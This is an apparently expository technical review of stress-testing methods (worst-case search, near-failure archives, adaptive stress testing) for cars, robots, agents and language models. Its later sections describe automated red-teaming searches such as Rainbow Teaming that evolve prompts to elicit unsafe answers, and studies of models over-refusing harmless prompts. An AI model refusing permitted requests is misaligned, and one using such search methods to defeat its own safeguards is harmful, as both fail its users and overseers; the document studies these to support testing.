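There is some direct evidence that the most damaging tests are often unrealistic. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) corrupted the inputs of image, language and code models with combinations of four changes, such as blur and brightness for images. Each change had six levels, including none, which gave 1,296 combinations. The researchers ran them all and identified the Pareto set, which contains the best compromises between damage and resemblance to the original input.

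They then measured how quickly different searches found these compromises. Averaged over a whole run, a search for damage alone had found between 18.5 and 38.4 per cent of them, depending on the model and the measure of resemblance. Running the combinations in random order found about 50 per cent. The damage-only search wasn't designed for this task, but the result shows that many of the inputs it tries are more distorted than they need to be.

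Optimising a single score may still work. Arif and colleagues also tried two searches that maximised the lower of the damage and resemblance scores. In five of eight comparisons, at least one of these searches found the compromises faster than their own method, which deliberately keeps a spread of them. A tester worried about unrealistic worst cases can therefore include realism in the score before giving up on optimisation.

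### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing has a third goal, which is to find the most likely way for the system to fail. It treats disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements, as the actions of a program that learns by trial and error. The program is rewarded for causing a failure through likely disturbances. If the disturbances at successive steps are independent, the quantity to maximise is

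likelihood of the run = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₜ), among runs that end in failure

where p(x₁) is the probability of the first disturbance and t is the number of steps. Suppose a car crashes after one sensor error with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or after three smaller errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The three smaller errors have a combined probability of 1 in 8,000, so the method prefers the single error, even if the other crash would be worse.

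The method needs a probability model, and its answer can change with that model. For the braking car, suppose speed and gap are independent and normally distributed. Speed has a mean of 14 m/s and a standard deviation of 3 m/s, and the gap has a mean of 45 m and a standard deviation of 10 m. The most likely failure is then at about 17.9 m/s with a gap of 29 m. If the standard deviation of speed is 5 m/s instead, the most likely failure moves to about 20.5 m/s with a gap of about 36.5 m.

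Both answers lie on the failure boundary. This happens whenever typical conditions are safe and probability falls steadily away from them, because going further into the failing region only makes the test less likely. Adaptive stress testing therefore tends to return a near-failure, but only one. The likelihood of that failure also isn't the system's failure rate, since many less likely failures may add up to a larger total.

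### Results for shared control

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random search and with CMA-ES, which searched only for the worst scenarios. Each method varied five errors in a simulated user's path and the positions of two or three bottles. Each scenario's score was the time the robot took to reach the right bottle, with a limit of 10 seconds. They ran each method five times, with 10,000 scenarios per run.

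The researchers measured diversity on maps with two features. One was the distance between the bottles, and the other was either how rationally the user behaved or how far the user's path strayed from a straight line. The table gives the average share of the map that each method filled.

| Features of the map | Random search | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
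| distance and path error, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| distance and path error, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

The sum of the scores on the map was also 51 to 123 per cent higher for MAP-Elites than for CMA-ES. However, dividing each sum by the number of filled cells gives CMA-ES the higher average on all three maps, with 7.3 to 8.4 seconds compared with 6.4 to 7.8 seconds for MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites therefore had the higher sums because it filled more cells, including some with easy scenarios.

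The time limit also made it impossible to identify a single worst scenario. Every run that timed out scored 10 seconds, whether the robot had nearly reached the right bottle or was stuck at the wrong one.

The map revealed a failure that the researchers had not expected. When one bottle stood directly behind the other, the robot could stop at the front one even though the simulated user was steering almost perfectly towards the back one. This happened partly because a cost function fell near any bottle, which made the robot too confident that it had reached the right one. When the researchers removed that part of the function, the robot reached the correct bottle. An optimiser could have returned this scenario, but with the same score as timeouts caused by very poor steering. On the map it stood out because it was in an area where the user steered well.

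The simulated users also pushed the joystick only gently when the arm was near a point on their planned path. A real user could have pushed harder and freed the robot, although this would have taken some effort. The researchers reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with joystick input.

### Results for models that control robots

Zhao and colleagues ran Q-DEG and CMA-ES for 3,200 rollouts each on three robot models. Q-DEG searched for frequent failures that produced different internal activations, while CMA-ES searched only for frequent failures.

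All methods found hundreds of near-failures, meaning environments where the robot both failed and succeeded within four rollouts. CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG except on π0.5, a robust model on which Q-DEG found more. CMA-ES's environments were less diverse because they tended to cluster around a few arrangements. Zhao and colleagues plot these results as curves and give exact numbers only for uniform sampling, which found an average of 29 near-failures on OpenVLA-OFT and 179 on π0.5.

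They also tested whether the environments were useful for training. For each method, they fine-tuned the model on its successful rollouts in that method's near-failure environments, holding out a fifth of the environments for evaluation. They measured success on the standard tasks and on the held-out environments from random variation, CMA-ES and Q-DEG. The table gives the average over these four test sets.

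| Model | Before fine-tuning | After random variation | After CMA-ES | After Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Q-DEG had the highest average success rate for every model, but its lead over CMA-ES ranged from 14.4 percentage points on OpenVLA-OFT to 1.7 points on π0.5. The success rates have no error ranges, so the 1.7-point lead may be due to chance. Fine-tuning π0-FAST with CMA-ES's environments made it worse.

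Including a method's own environments in the average may favour that method. But Q-DEG also beat CMA-ES for all three models on the standard tasks and the random variations, which came from neither search. CMA-ES did better in only one of the 12 comparisons, on the environments it had generated for π0.5. The model succeeded there 69.2 per cent of the time after training on CMA-ES's environments and 58.0 per cent after training on Q-DEG's. A developer who expects the robot to meet one particular kind of difficulty may therefore do better to concentrate training on it.

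Fine-tuning also lowered success on the standard tasks for every model and method. For π0-FAST, success fell from 96.8 per cent to 89.6 per cent after Q-DEG and to 82.6 per cent after CMA-ES.

### Counting different kinds of failure

*The Pursuit of Diversity* compares two tools for testing agents that learn by trial and error. INDAGO searches for tests with a high predicted chance of failure. INDAGO-Nexus also favours tests that differ from those it has already selected. After running the selected tests, the researchers grouped failures with similar movements and counted each group as one unique failure. They ran each tool 50 times.

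For a simulated self-driving car, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 5.5 unique failures, compared with 3 for INDAGO, which is the paper's headline gain of 83 per cent. INDAGO-Nexus's results varied greatly between runs, with an interquartile range of 6. For a parking agent, INDAGO-Nexus found 7 unique failures and INDAGO found 5, but INDAGO had more failures in total, with a median of 14.5 compared with 10. For a walking humanoid, each tool found one unique failure, and INDAGO again found more in total.

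The benefit of adding diversity as a goal also depended on how INDAGO-Nexus chose its final tests. In the parking experiment, the versions that ignored diversity at this step and picked the test with the highest predicted chance of failure found only 3 or 4 unique failures, fewer than INDAGO.

Mazouni and colleagues tested similar agents, comparing MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and with MDPFuzz, a tool that mutates starting situations and favours those that lead to unfamiliar sequences of events. They did not include a worst-case optimiser. Each method ran 5,000 tests, with ten repetitions. The table gives the number of faults relative to random testing.

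| System | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-legged walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| lunar lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

Whether the faults were more diverse depended on the measure. On a map of where and how fast the lunar lander first touched the ground, MAP-Elites filled 189 per cent more cells with failures than random testing did. But the final states of its failures were up to 30 per cent closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in various places and then often crashed into the same edge of the terrain. On the other two systems, no method filled significantly more cells with failures than random testing.

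An experiment in *Dynasto* shows that optimisation can find more failures without clearly finding more kinds. The first stage trained a car to cause collisions. In the second stage, either a genetic algorithm or random search varied the starting positions, speeds and lanes while the trained car repeated its earlier manoeuvres. The genetic algorithm found more valid failures than random search on both driving programs, with 31 per cent more on one. It found about 10 per cent more groups of similar failures, but that difference was not statistically significant.

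This is weak evidence about near-failure archives because neither second-stage search used one. The two versions also shared a first stage that took 3,000 of the 4,000 tests, so they differed only in the remaining 1,000. The failures were still less varied than their number suggests, since about 200 distinct failures on each program fell into only about 12 groups.

### Limits of these comparisons

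Most of these studies evaluate the optimiser on much more than its final answer. Fontaine and Nikolaidis, for example, put every scenario that CMA-ES visited on the map, not just the worst one. This helps CMA-ES in the comparison, but it means the study didn't test what happens when an engineer receives only one worst case. A tester who already runs worst-case searches can build an archive by saving all the results and applying an archive rule to them afterwards.

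Many of the archives also collect severe failures. Fontaine and Nikolaidis keep the slowest scenario in each cell, and Mazouni and colleagues keep the one with the lowest reward. Their results support searching for varied failures, but they don't show that near-failures are more useful than severe ones. Fontaine and Nikolaidis mention that a search could aim for a chosen level of performance instead of the worst, but leave this for future work. That would be closer to searching for the failure boundary. Only one of these studies, by Zhao and colleagues, counts near-failures directly, and its search still favours environments where the robot fails three times out of four.

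None of the studies measures whether engineers repair a system better or faster with an archive than with a worst case. The fine-tuning in the Q-DEG experiment comes closest, but an engineer may need only one clear example to find a programming error.

### The braking car with a minimum gap of 12 m

Suppose the braking car's validity domain now includes only gaps of at least 12 m. The table compares four kinds of search, including one that finds the worst case in each 5 m/s speed band. The first probability model above determines which failure is most likely.

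| Search | Tests reported | Margins (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case overall | v = 25, g = 12 | −39.6 |
| Worst case in each speed band | v = 10, 15, 20 and 25, all with g = 12 | +0.8, −9.6, −23.0, −39.6 |
| Near-failure archive | v = 12, g = 14.7; v = 16, g = 24.1; v = 24, g = 47.6 | −0.3, +0.1, −0.4 |
| Most likely failure | v = 17.9, g = 29 | about 0 |

In the overall worst case, the car travels 12.5 m before it starts braking, so it hits the obstacle at its full speed of 25 m/s. In the archive's test at 24 m/s, it hits at only about 2.5 m/s. Someone designing a bumper or estimating injuries needs the first result, because the archive would understate how severe a collision can be.

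But the worst case doesn't show which part of the car needs improvement. Even with an instant reaction, these brakes would need 39.1 m to stop from 25 m/s, so reacting faster could not prevent the collision. If the tester also excludes gaps that are too short for an instant reaction, the worst case becomes v = 25, g = 39.1, with a margin of −12.5 m. The whole shortfall is then due to the 0.5 s reaction time, which the engineer may be able to reduce.

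An engineer could use the archive to set a speed limit slightly below 16 m/s for a road where obstacles may appear at 24 m. The archive has no test below 10 m/s because the car doesn't come within 0.5 m of failing at those speeds. Even in the worst case for the lowest speed band, the car passes with 0.8 m to spare.

The searches also differ in how well they detect a new fault. Suppose a software update doubles the reaction time at speeds below 15 m/s. The overall worst case stays at −39.6 m, so it does not reveal the fault. An archive search on the new version would find that, at 12 m/s, the car now begins to fail at a gap of 21 m instead of 15 m. The worst case in the lowest speed band would also reveal the fault, because its margin drops from +0.8 m to −4.3 m. Dividing the domain into bands gives worst-case search some of the diversity of an archive, provided the tester chooses useful bands.

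### Choosing a search or combining them

Worst-case search is the better choice when the requirement is a strict limit, the score measures the right hazard and the tester can describe the valid inputs accurately. It is also better for estimating severity and for systems that may have no failures. A near-failure archive is more useful when the tester wants to know where safe operation ends, compare versions across the whole domain or collect varied examples for retraining, or when the worst case is obvious before the search. Adaptive stress testing suits a tester who has good data on how often conditions occur and wants to deal with the most likely failure first.

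The methods can share a budget and a record of results:

1. Write the validity rules and run worst-case searches from several starting points. Save every test. If the lowest margin is well above zero, report it and spend the remaining budget looking for a worse test, since there may be no boundary to map.

2. If a valid test fails, test points on the line between it and an ordinary passing test. For the braking car, the line from v = 25, g = 12 to v = 14, g = 45 crosses the boundary near 18.7 m/s and 31 m. Seven runs, each halving the remaining interval, locate the crossing to within 0.1 m/s and 0.3 m. This provides the first boundary pair.

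3. Use that pair and other passing tests to start a near-failure search, and offer it the tests already saved. Keep some of the starting tests far from the worst case, because there may be another failing region that the first searches missed.

4. Group the near-failures by likely cause and run a short worst-case search within each group. The engineer then knows where each kind of failure begins and has an estimate of how severe it can become.

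5. If there are reliable data on operating conditions, estimate how likely each kind of failure is. Deal first with those that are likely or severe, and keep the others for testing later versions.

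## Applying the method to language models and agents

A language model answers a written prompt, and an agent is a language model that can also call software tools, often over a long conversation. A tester can search for near-failures in either, but several parts of the method change. In the braking-car example, the search program can always try a test halfway between a pass and a failure. It can't do this with two sentences, so it usually uses a language model to rewrite a stored prompt. It also has to measure distance by comparing texts. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, groups prompts by how similar their wording is and uses no grid.

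The same prompt can also get different answers, because a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one at random from several likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Finally, a formula can rarely determine whether an answer is a failure, so another model, called the judge, classifies it.

### Grid archives of failing prompts

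*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) used MAP-Elites to collect prompts that cause unsafe answers. Its grid has ten categories of risk and ten styles of request, so it holds 100 prompts. In each round, the program chooses a stored prompt and a cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. A judge then compares the answer to the new prompt with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. It repeats the comparison several times, varying the order of the answers, and the program keeps the prompt whose answer was judged more unsafe in the majority of comparisons.

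Because the program chooses the cell in advance, it doesn't check that the new prompt belongs there. A full grid is therefore weak evidence of diversity. When the researchers removed a filter that rejects near-copies of the parent prompt, the share of successful prompts rose from 92 to 99 per cent, but a measure of overlap between the prompts' wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A separate experiment with trivia questions used a grid based on topic, question word and length. The method filled 97 per cent of the cells, compared with 90 per cent when the program wrote every question from scratch.

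A successor, *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), uses a 25 × 25 grid. Its descriptors are how indirect a request is and how much authority its context claims, and a language model scores both. Two judges rate each answer from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest rating is the prompt's score. Each cell keeps its highest-scoring prompt, and a score above 0.5 counts as a failure. The table gives the results after 15,000 queries per model.

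| Model | Cells filled | Cells with a failure | Average score of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.0% | 370 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3% | 146 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72.3% | 0 | 0.47 |

The search filled more cells for GPT-5-Mini than for any other model but found no failures, so the share of filled cells can't stand in for the number of failures. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) reports the two separately and shows that a search with high coverage can still miss a severe failure. Shihab and Afrin used an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities and marked every cell the search reached as repaired. When the search had covered 96 per cent of the cells, the worst remaining cell still had 62 per cent of the original maximum severity.

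### Why these archives are not near the boundary

All three methods keep the worst failure found in each cell, which favours prompts that fail reliably. Suppose one prompt in a cell produces an unsafe answer half the time and another does so 95 per cent of the time. If the judge compares one answer from each and only one is unsafe, it will be the second prompt's answer 19 times out of 20. The method will therefore probably discard the first prompt, which is the near-failure.

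GPT-5-Mini's average score of 0.47 is just below the threshold for failure, but this may be due to the scoring formula and doesn't show that the model was close to giving an unsafe answer. The score appears to give equal weight to the judges' yes-or-no votes and their average confidence. If so, an answer that both judges vote safe can't score above 0.50, which is GPT-5-Mini's highest score.

### What a near-failure archive of prompts would store

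One option is to store prompts with an intermediate failure rate. If r is the share of runs that fail, a suitable quality score is

score = 1 − |2r − 1|

The score is 1 for a prompt that fails half the time and 0 for one that always passes or always fails, so each cell of the archive keeps the prompt whose failure rate is closest to one half.

The other option is to store boundary pairs. Suppose a model answers "How do I stop a running program?" but refuses "How do I kill a running program?" Both requests are harmless, so the refusal is a failure, and changing one word is enough to cause it.

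*Safety for Whom?* (2026) defines the refusal boundary with pairs of political prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. A model passes both tests if it refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one. These pairs mark the boundary the developer wants, which may differ from the model's actual boundary.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models change their answers to the same harmful request. Four models each answered 876 requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one label, and 7 to 12 per cent had fewer than 16 of their 20 answers under the same label. A tester could use these unstable requests to start a near-failure archive, although some vary only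 between partial and full compliance and so may count as failures every time.

The share of requests that were unstable varied by topic. For one model, 89 per cent of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22 per cent of those about hacking and none of those about self-harm. Without descriptors or a distance rule, copyright requests would fill most of the archive.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* gives a rough idea of how many runs it takes to find such prompts. This 2026 study ran each candidate request four times on Claude Opus 5 and had two judges label the responses. It kept a request if the judges agreed on at least three responses and at least one of those was a refusal. Only 10 per cent of candidates qualified when the model writing them had just a written description of what to produce, compared with 70 per cent when it saw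 examples of requests that Opus had declined and others that Opus had always answered. The number of runs per usable request therefore fell from 40 to about six. The rule also accepts requests that Opus always refuses, so a near-failure search would have to add the condition that Opus answered at least once.

To find harmless prompts that models refuse, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones that still look suspicious. For each language, they took 120 prompts that several models refused and calculated the average direction, in a model's internal activations, from harmful prompts to these. They then ranked the other candidates by how closely they followed that direction. The resulting test set has 8,400 prompts, with 100 for each combination of seven languages and 12 categories.

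This ranking avoids running the model repeatedly on every candidate, but it requires access to the activations. It also measures only direction, not distance, so a prompt can rank highly whether the model refuses it half the time or always. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) moves further from the boundary because it uses evolutionary search to find harmless prompts with the highest refusal score.

None of these studies combines a search for intermediate failure rates with an archive that keeps the prompts different from one another. Both techniques exist, but there are no results showing how well they work together.

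### How judge errors fill an archive

A search gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 5 per cent of safe answers as failures, and one cell receives 50 independent candidates whose answers are all safe. The chance of at least one false failure is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

In a grid of 100 such cells, about 92 would contain a false failure even though the model had made no errors. These entries tend to stay in the archive, because a safe answer can replace one only if the judge makes another mistake.

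The table compares ways to reduce the problem for 50 safe candidates. It assumes that the judge's errors are independent, and that the program calls a second judge or reruns a prompt only after the first judge reports a failure.

| Rule for entering the archive | Chance of a false entry | Model answers | Judge verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failing verdict | 92% | 50 | 50 |
| A second judge must agree | 12% | 50 | about 53 |
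| Two reruns must also fail | 0.6% | about 55 | about 55 |
| 1 to 3 failures in 4 runs | nearly 100% | 200 | 200 |
| 4 to 12 failures in 16 runs | 30% | 800 | 800 |

Requiring two more failures takes few runs and works well for severe failures, but it would discard three-quarters of the prompts that fail half the time. The rule of one to three failures in four runs is especially vulnerable to judge errors, because a single error makes a safe prompt look like a near-failure. Running each candidate 16 times is safer but takes many more runs. The tester can avoid much of this by running each candidate four times and giving the other 12 runs only to those with at least one failure. For 50 safe candidates, this takes about 311 runs instead of 800, though it misses one in 16 of the prompts that fail half the time.

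In practice, judges often make the same mistakes. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's errors, the chance of a false entry is 72 per cent instead of 12. Rerunning the prompt doesn't help much if its subject misleads the judge. People can review the final archive, which for a grid of 100 cells means reading 100 answers, but they disagree too. When Samvelyan and colleagues checked 100 answers, human reviewers agreed with each other 83 per cent of the time and with two automatic judges 81 and 78 per cent. In their cybersecurity experiment, the automatic judge marked every archive entry as a failure, while human experts confirmed 80 to 94 per cent.

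*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used a simpler judge that looks for phrases typical of refusals. Its archive filled 36 of 216 cells and kept the highest score in each. A manual check of 50 answers found that the judge was wrong about 12 per cent of the time, mostly because it scored ambiguous answers as refusals. It never mistook a refusal for compliance in that sample, but the sample contained at most 50 refusals, so the true rate of that error could still be 6 per cent or more.

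The best remedy is to replace the judge with an exact check where possible. Shihab and Afrin tested models that score the steps of a mathematical solution. They could compare each final answer with the known correct one, so they didn't need a judge to decide whether an edited solution was wrong.

### Evaluation suites as archives

Developers often want to know whether an update has broken an agent. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) treats the test suite for this purpose as an archive. A language model extracted 30 requirements from the rules for an airline's customer service agent and wrote three scenarios for each: an ordinary case, an edge case, and a difficult but legitimate request. Yadav then introduced seven defects, one at a time, such as removing the tool that cancels reservations, and ran each of the 90 scenarios once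 with the original agent and once with each defect.

A suite detects a defect if it meets two conditions:

- The pass rate falls by more than 10 percentage points.
- A 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall excludes zero.

To calculate the interval, a program draws 90 scenarios at random from the suite, allowing repeats, and keeps each scenario's results for the two versions of the agent together. It then calculates the fall in the pass rate. It repeats the draw and the calculation 2,000 times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the values.

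The generated suite detected one of the seven defects, and a suite of 50 hand-written tasks detected none. The main reason is that most scenarios don't involve the part that changed. Only 12 of the 90 involved cancelling a reservation, and the original agent passed eight of these. Removing the tool made all eight fail, but that could lower the pass rate by at most 8/90, or 9 points. More generally, if b of the scenarios that a defect can affect passed before, then in a suite of N scenarios

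largest fall the defect can cause = b/N

On the hand-written suite, removing the tool made all three relevant tasks that had passed fail, but total passes rose from 25 to 27 because results on other tasks changed. On the 12 relevant scenarios in the generated suite, performance fell by 67 points, with an interval from 42 to 92. Yadav therefore recommends scoring each part of the archive separately, although he chose this analysis after seeing the main results.

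The type of scenario also affected which defects were detected. A suite of 30 ordinary cases detected none of them. When Yadav drew 30 scenarios at random from all three types, 5 of 20 draws detected a defect that made the agent transfer every customer to a human. Edge cases and difficult requests are more likely to lead to a transfer, so they give this defect more chances to appear.

Single runs were unreliable. When Yadav reran the seven hand-written tasks that involve cancellation three times each, the original agent passed only 3 of 21 runs, all on the same task. Removing the tool then lowered the pass rate by 14 points, compared with 43 in the single runs. The judge's verdicts matched automatic checks in only 75 per cent of 488 conversations, which added further uncertainty. Repeating the tests would have cost little, since running and judging all 1,120 airline conversations cost $3.17.

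### Why near-failures are sensitive and unstable

Yadav did not select tests near the failure boundary, but such tests could make small changes easier to detect. Suppose an update lowers an agent's odds of passing each test by 40 per cent. Its pass rate would fall from 95 to 92 per cent on one test, and from 50 to 37.5 per cent on another. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the tester would need about 1,000 runs of each version with tests like the first, but about 240 with tests like the second.

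If a test passes half the time, two runs of an unchanged agent will give different results half the time. With 90 such tests, each run once per version, the pass rate would move by more than 10 percentage points in about one comparison in six, even if the agent had not changed. The tester should therefore run near-failures several times and compare their pass rates, and use stable tests to check requirements that the agent must always meet.

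Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use the same sensitivity to find out whether a company has changed the model behind an online service. They look for inputs where two tokens are almost tied as the first token of the answer. If only these two are in contention, the chance of the first is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s/T))

where s is its lead in raw score and T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a change of 0.01 in the lead moves a tied token from 50 to 73 per cent. If the token leads by 1, the same change has practically no effect.

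The researchers find such inputs by sending random text three times at the lowest available temperature and keeping any input that produces more than one first token. For most of the services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They report that monitoring these inputs costs one-thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that sees only the output. But a detected change may be harmless, since a different first token doesn't mean the answer is worse.
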